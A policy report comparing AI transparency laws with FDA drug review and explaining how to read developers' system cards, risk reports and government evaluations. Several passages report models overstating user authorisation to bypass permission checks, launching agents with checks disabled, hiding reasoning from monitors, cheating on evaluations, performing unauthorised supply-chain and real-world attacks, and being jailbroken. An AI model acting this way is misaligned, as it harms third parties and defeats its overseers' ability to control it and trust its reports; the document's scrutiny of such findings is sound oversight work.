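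OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI's new framework lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It therefore had no manipulation tier to assign, and manipulation is not on California's list of catastrophic harms. For cyber offence and weapons, OpenAI could argue that results under the Preparedness Framework address the same risks.

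Loss of control is a harder case for OpenAI. The company calls most of these tiers exploratory too, but it says it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and reviews each category's tiers before accepting any remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI may have an answer, for instance that other tests in the system cards amount to such a summary, but an outsider cannot find that answer by looking for the tiers.

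California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigation followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Bonta wants more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. A subpoena gathers evidence and does not mean that the company broke the law. California is not known to have fined any developer under SB 53.

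The law may not have required a report on the hack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that SB 53 did not cover it, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. This may be because the statute's definitions can easily exclude a break-in that injures nobody. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and tests designed to bring out such deception are exempt.

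### Can California verify what developers write?

Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has roughly followed that pattern. A nonprofit read system cards, and a subpoena followed a publicised attack. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations to the attorney general, so there may also be complaints that outsiders do not know about.

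Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since AI changes too fast for lawmakers to be sure which rules would work. In their account, the law trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They think its success depends on choices California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

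Carnegie discloses that several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, so the moves matter mainly to anyone citing it as an outside view.

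The critics have the stronger argument about verification, based on the text of the statute. California can sue, and it receives some confidential summaries. But SB 53 does not require any official to check a transparency report against the underlying test results, and developers do not have to submit those results. An FDA reviewer starts with the sponsor's data, whereas California's lawyers would first have to suspect a problem and then demand the evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves call for a stronger system of verification, so the two sides disagree less about what California lacks than about how to describe the law.

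### What the EU Model Report contains

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a model can fall under the European rules but not SB 53. The Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Developers can choose to meet these duties by following the code of practice. Regulators presume that companies that follow the code comply with the Act, which gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

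The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these models. Under it, a company must give the AI Office a Model Report with:

- a description of the model's design, training method and data, versions and expected uses, along with the principles it is meant to follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything);
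- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, including the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities and, where applicable, comparisons with human performance;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks;
- an estimate of each systemic risk, comparing the model with its safeguards in place and the model with its abilities fully drawn out;
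- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
- the safeguards and their limitations, as well as the measures that protect the model from theft;
- any available reports by independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using such evaluators;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- news that could change the wider risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow.

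The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

This is closer to what a drug company gives the FDA than to anything in SB 53. The random samples are especially useful because a regulator can check whether the scoring makes sense without relying on examples the company picked. The AI Office also gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

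The FDA has the evidence for months before it makes a decision, but a company does not have to give the AI Office its Model Report until it puts the model on the market. The company can send the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The code therefore gives the office no fixed period to read the full report before release.

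Companies must update the report when something materially undermines their case for accepting the risks, and send the update within five business days of approving it internally. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete the update before the changed version goes on the market. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. The FDA does not routinely post its reviews when it approves an existing drug for a new use, so the code requires more on this point, although the public may not see the updated reports.

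### When the public gets a summary

Under the code, a company must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code does not explain when publication is necessary, and in practice the company makes the first judgment. The company does not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. When a summary is required, it must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

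So a missing summary does not prove a breach. The company may have decided that publication was unnecessary or that the model qualified for the exemption. It may also regard its system card as the summary, because the code does not prescribe a title or format.

It can be hard to tell which OpenAI document serves as the EU summary of a model's report. The company presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its EU framework, not of any one model's report. In the same text, OpenAI writes that it records its results in a Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under the Californian law, and that it publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. But the EU report can remain confidential, while the Californian one must be public. A reader who wants the EU summary for an OpenAI model may have only the system card.

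### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

The companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Model Report. Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and can show compliance in another way, but it has not committed to a Model Report in this form.

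The rules applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls starting on August 2, 2026. Unlike the American testing institutes, it can order a recall, though only after a model's release. None of these powers makes a Model Report public.

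The AI Office may need more staff to use the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission, when they presented it in 2025, to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). It too requires published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, and *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and went further by requiring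 large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that nobody systematically checks what developers write. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no system card from 2026 has been through an audit that Illinois required.

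### Duties by regime

| Regime and document | Who receives it | When | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report, all frontier developers | The public | By the time of deployment | Seven basic facts, none about risk |
| California: additions for large developers | The public | By the time of deployment | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework |
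| California: framework, large developers | The public | Review at least yearly; material changes out within 30 days | Ten set topics, with content and thresholds chosen by the developer |
| California: internal-use risk, large developers | Office of Emergency Services only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary of any assessment |
| California: critical safety incidents, all frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if danger is imminent | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
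| EU code: Model Report | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Full relevant results, methods, random samples, safeguards and available outside reports |
| EU code: summary of the Model Report | The public | Only if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk; no deadline given | High-level results and safeguards |
| New York: framework and transparency report | The public | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
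| Illinois: annual audit, large developers | An independent auditor carries it out | Duty begins January 1, 2028 | A check of the developer's compliance with the law |

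## Reading a developer's own report

A system card corresponds to a drug sponsor's submission, not to an FDA review. But the FDA gets the data behind a submission, while readers of a system card get only the developer's summary and have to decide how far to trust it. They can still start by asking, as an FDA reviewer would, which version of the product the company tested and what result would have changed its conclusion.

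### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and hacking, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted users. The company has since published cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and for version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The cards cover the main safety topics in the same order, so a reader who knows one card can find things in the next.

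| Chapter | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability, and the safeguards against its misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model when it acts on its own, and attacks that feed it hidden instructions |
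| Alignment assessment | 49 | Whether the model misleads people, breaks rules or evades oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | How the model describes its own circumstances and preferences |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, healthcare and other uses |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for catastrophic risks. A reader with only an hour would do best to read the chapter on this policy, because it contains the judgments that most resemble an FDA decision. The capabilities chapter is longer but mainly useful to buyers.

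### Tests of what the model can do

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to remove whatever makes it refuse, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic reports four main hacking tests, including one based on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5, a model from July, on almost all the hacking tests in the card. For biology, the company used both exercises involving people and automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences.

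A high score does not always lead to a finding of high risk. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to be "saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Both are fair objections, but a test with these flaws also can't show that the model is below the threshold, so readers should not treat the inconclusive result as a pass.

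### Tests of the safeguards

These evaluations test how the model behaves with its protections on. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. Anthropic also reports that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how many people tried to find one, for how long and with what access, so it helps to read the sections on internal and external robustness testing before repeating the claim.

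Developers usually describe a model more favourably in the launch announcement than in the system card. The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) leads with the best scores of any model to date on the company's main alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This result shows that the company is relying more on the extra safeguards it uses in production and less on the model's own refusals. Because Anthropic ran the tests without those safeguards, they don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

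### The alignment assessment

The longest chapter covers how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. Much of it comes from an automated audit, in which Anthropic observes the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also reports monitoring the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. It caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no long-term deception and no deliberate underperformance on tests.

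A few lines later, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The two findings are best read together, because a monitor that finds no deception is less reassuring when the model is better at hiding it. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by including sections on the audit's possible blind spots and on the reliability of the whole assessment. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Anthropic trained Claude.

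### What outside testers add

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the September 1 card. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It used their findings in its risk judgments and launch decision.

The Opus 5.5 card includes a section by METR, which METR (2026) also published on its own website with a note on how it came about. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, one of which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

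METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", referring to its judgment on AI research. That may well be accurate, but a hurried reader could think METR had confirmed the threshold judgment. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the outside tester's own description of its task. An FDA reviewer is also in a stronger position than METR was here, because the sponsor cannot edit the FDA's review.

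### The judgment against the company's own threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic reached the same judgment about Opus 5.5, partly because that model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A reader therefore needs the Mythos 5.1 card to follow the Opus 5.5 card.

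The card for version 5.2, which Anthropic launched on November 9, shows how much judgment is involved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

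Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. But he complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher score would have met it, and he described such judgments as ultimately a matter of "vibes". Readers of a system card's biology chapter can see the scores and the verdict, but not the rule used to reach the verdict. For aducanumab, by contrast, Biogen had named its main measure in advance, and even the drug's supporters at the FDA agreed that Study 301 had failed.

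### How OpenAI's and Google's cards differ

OpenAI publishes its card as a web page, along with a shorter safety overview in which it describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it launched Astra to an initial group of customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. The change log lists several clarifications, including which tests OpenAI built after it had trained the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded the section's limitations to say that an absence of observed failures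 does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Google's model cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes them as "simple, structured overviews". Google puts the full results for some models in separate safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Someone who reads only the model card may wrongly conclude that Google did little testing.

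Readers may also have to follow references from one card to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card lists a few limitations, then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and the rules on acceptable use. This saves time for readers who know the earlier card, but makes it harder to tell what the company checked again for the new model.

Google's dates are also harder to interpret. Its public list gives each card one "published or updated" date. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, is marked "Updated 13 October 2026", so a reader can't tell whether the first version appeared on release day. Google has published a model card late before. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson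 said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A risk report covers more than a single release, including how the developer uses its models internally and whether its protections work in practice. Anthropic piloted this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

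The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February. It presents its case on sabotage as a series of claims. The first is about what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models and the behaviour that training rewards, and the next is about what the alignment tests found. This structure lets a critic attack one claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

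The second edition came out on August 14 and runs to 186 pages. It is organised around three threat models, or ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe:

- misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and the consequences could be severe;
- automated research and development, where AI speeds up the creation of more powerful AI;
- chemical and biological weapons, with separate ratings for known and novel ones.

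Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had seen its models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. In July, it had also begun disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain.

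So the new label does not mean that Anthropic measured a higher risk. The published argument was not enough to determine the rating, and Anthropic used its discretion. To its credit, it chose the more worrying label, but a company could use the same discretion to choose a more reassuring one.

Anthropic's rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence than before. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that confidence fell because the company's best tests of the relevant tasks have saturated. The evidence for a rating can weaken while the rating stays the same, so readers should compare the reasons given in the two editions as well as the ratings.

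### The failures Anthropic disclosed

The most striking disclosure is that Anthropic's blocking of help with biological weapons was off from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms used by contractors who rate the model's answers to help train it. Anthropic normally does this blocking with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations. About 133 million chats took place without it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That count includes all chats on those platforms in the period, whether or not anyone asked about weapons.

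Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It now writes that its earlier analysis "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also revised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

A second failure happened on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological blocking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

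The February report left the contractors' platforms out of its analysis altogether, so no reader could have found the gap by checking its reasoning. When a developer describes its safeguards, it therefore helps to list everyone who can reach the model (customers, staff, contractors, outside testers) and check whether the report covers each group. FDA inspectors make similar checks when they visit trial sites, but unlike a report's readers, they can find a site's problems themselves.

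### What these reports offer that FDA files do not

An FDA file can include many of a drug's problems, usually because the law required the sponsor to submit unfavourable results or because a reviewer noticed them. Anthropic described its failures with the contractors voluntarily. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He considers the August edition moderately good news overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and did not expect the company to reveal them all. His judgement assumes that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders cannot check.

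The August report also corrects an earlier judgment. A developer can update its public assessment every few months, whereas final FDA reviews stay fixed.

Developers can also publish faster than the FDA. Anthropic released the Opus 5.5 card on the day it launched the model, so a buyer could read the developer's evidence before using the model. But early versions contain errors, and developers edit cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Figures in three sections had the wrong model's name on them, and the company corrected them two days later. Anyone quoting a card should note the date of the version and read the change log.

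### Common faults and how to spot them

*AI Transparency Atlas*, a December 2025 study, shows how uneven this documentation is. The researchers examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. They then designed a 23-item scoring system, based partly on the EU AI Act, that gave the most weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Language models collected the public documents for 50 AI models and scored the documents for completeness. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points for missing information about deceptive behaviour.

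The scores measure whether a company covered a topic, not whether its claims are true or whether it keeps its promises. xAI did well in the study, but it released a coding model with a dishonesty score above the limit in xAI's own framework. A careful reader has to examine the claims themselves, and three faults are common enough to check for in every report.

A developer's report may give a percentage without the total behind it. Anthropic's executive summary, for example, gives a figure of "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored responses with no total beside it, so a reader has to look for one in the section on internal monitoring. The percentage sounds negligible, but if there were 10 million responses, it could mean almost 1,000 incidents. Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 does give a full count, reporting that the model cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts. A reader needs the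 same two numbers, the count of incidents and the total, to judge a safety claim that something is "rare".

Another fault is using evidence from a different model. Developers save many versions during training and may not release the one they tested. The September 1 card is fairly clear about this, because Anthropic states that it used the final versions unless it specifies otherwise. But the executive summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", while the methods section says it has none. Anthropic probably tested the model without safeguards that would still apply to vetted customers, but the reader has to infer this.

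Developers sometimes report tests of a different model from the one they are releasing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* bases its frontier safety assessment on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. That is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model should pose less danger. It works less well for safeguards or honesty, which don't necessarily rise or fall with ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise cites the "very low" alignment risk of the earlier Fable 5. Three weeks after that card, Anthropic's August report raised its misalignment rating to "low". Readers can find evidence taken from other models by searching the card for the names of earlier models and for words such as "preview", "snapshot" and "helpful-only".

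Lastly, the threshold may have changed since the previous card. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, the latest in April 2026, so two Gemini cards that both report a model reached no critical level may refer to different levels. Developers also change the names of topics. Anthropic's February report has a chapter on "sabotage", and its August report seems to cover most of the same ground under "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The safest method is to note which version of the framework a card cites and compare the wording of each threshold with that in the previous version.

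Small edits to a developer's report can matter. In February 2026, Anthropic reworded a commitment in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. The commitment had applied to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the edit changed that phrase to "all future frontier models". According to the change log, the new wording matches what Anthropic had promised in the Opus 4.5 card, so the edit probably corrected a misquotation rather than weakening the commitment. But the two versions could cover different models, and only someone who read the change log or kept the first copy would know the wording had changed.

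## Reading UK and US government evaluation reports

UK AISI and CAISI did not build the models they report on, which makes their reports the closest AI equivalent to FDA reviews. They also run their own tests, while FDA reviewers mostly reanalyse data from the sponsor's trials. But the institutes or their governments decide what to publish, and since 2024 most of the reports on named models have covered only one risk, usually hacking.

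### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on October 22, 2024. They published their findings four weeks later, on November 19. So "pre-deployment" in the title of such a report refers to when the model was tested, and customers may have been using the model for weeks before the report is published.

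The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, so every subject except biology has two sets of results. Staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks, adjusted the prompts and software where something was holding the model back, and then ran the full set.

The institutes say they had access for "a limited period" but do not give the number of days. METR, by contrast, reports that it had Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. The institutes warn that users with more time will probably find better ways to use the model and more ways around its safeguards. The testers also spent much less on running the model than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks. Both points suggest treating the scores as a minimum.

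The institutes compared the new model with three that were already public: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. If a new model is no better at hacking than those, releasing it probably adds little danger. The testers tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models to avoid underestimating the new one, so the comparison may overstate Claude's ability relative to OpenAI's models. This makes the scores a poor guide for a buyer choosing between companies, and the institutes warn against using them that way.

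The main scores appear in a shorter web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Institute | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level challenges from a set of 47 | UK AISI | 36% solved | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
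| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% solved | 35% |

The new model did worse than the best comparison model in the US hacking tests and better in the UK ones, but the US difference is too small to mean much. The new model solved 13 of the 40 US challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers to those in training.

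US AISI tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading data tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested the model on biology but is not publishing those findings, according to both documents.

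The results on safeguards were the most worrying. Most of the public jailbreaks that US AISI tried got past the model's built-in protections. UK AISI also used its own attacks and found that testers could routinely get around the protections. The institutes add that other AI systems have the same weakness and that developers may have further defences.

The UK and US government testers gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release but made no recommendation about it. According to their report's disclaimer, nobody should read the results as an indication of whether the model is safe or appropriate to release. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in MIT's AI Agent Index, also records that the testers reported results but made no statement about safety or release. The FDA reviewers Krudys and Massie, by contrast, each had to say whether the agency should approve aducanumab.

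UK AISI had explained its caution a month earlier in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute considered the science too new for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It wanted eventually to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and decide in advance which test results would cross them, but it had only begun that work. Without such thresholds, a reader of the Sonnet report can learn that the model solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, but not what score would have been alarming.

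### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The second joint report also came out after the model's release. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the institutes published their findings on December 18. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development. It has no section on safeguards, so readers can't use it to compare o1's protections with Claude's.

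The o1 case also shows that a developer's mention of government testing can give readers little information. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that both institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes had already shared their initial findings with OpenAI. For 13 days, the public knew that two governments had examined the model but not what they had found. Readers who see a similar sentence in a new system card can look for the results on the institutes' websites and check whether the institutes tested the final version.

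Neither institute's list of publications shows a later joint report on an American model.

### What UK AISI has published since

UK AISI now mostly publishes short posts on single subjects. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, its index of posts, includes these on named models:

| Published | Model | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Misalignment | Tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 |
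| By April 20, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Index does not say whether testing came before release |
| Late April or early May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Index does not say whether testing came before release |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, compared with closed models | After release |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with CAISI) | Hacking | After launch, before the weights were public |
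| September 28, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, in simulations | Published 25 days after launch; index gives no test date |
| October 23, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Why the model attacked a real target during a test | Published more than four months after release |

Going by their titles and summaries, none of these posts covers chemical or biological weapons, although UK AISI listed them among its priorities in 2024. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have tested other models for biological risks, and found some, without publishing a report. The posts on hacking ability and the 2025 post on misalignment don't cover each other's topics.

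The findings can still be important. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview had improved significantly at simulated attacks with many steps, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The posts on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 cover what the models can do when told to, whereas the Astra post covers what the model chooses to do and doesn't measure how good it is at hacking.

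UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that models cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations, and that letting models use more computing power on a test changes how capable they appear. Both findings affect how to read its scores, so readers of a hacking report should look for the limit on computing power and an explanation of how the testers handled cheating.

The depth of the testing is harder to judge. In its 2024 post, UK AISI described three tiers that it was piloting:

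- light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting;
- standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual work, such as devising new attacks and looking closely at individual successes and failures;
- elevated tests take several weeks, use experts to probe the model, and may compare people who have the model's help with people who do not.

A worrying result in one tier was supposed to trigger testing at the next. A report that describes only automated tests probably corresponds to the light tier, and UK AISI warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. UK AISI also planned to draft and review each report, including the kind of headline findings it expected, before it received the model. This should make it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, but outsiders can check that only if UK AISI publishes the plan.

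UK AISI has also tested models without publishing a separate report. Anthropic wrote that the institute helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but UK AISI's index has no post on that work. Anthropic can describe such results in its system card, but then it chooses which ones to include.

UK AISI has published evidence of its own mistakes, which suggests that protecting its reputation is not its only aim. During what it called a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI released an incident report, then the October analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way, along with an update on tightening its security.

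### CAISI's 40 evaluations and its few reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then it had published about five reports, including two from 2024. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several models and the department did not list the evaluations it counted, but most of the work is clearly not public.

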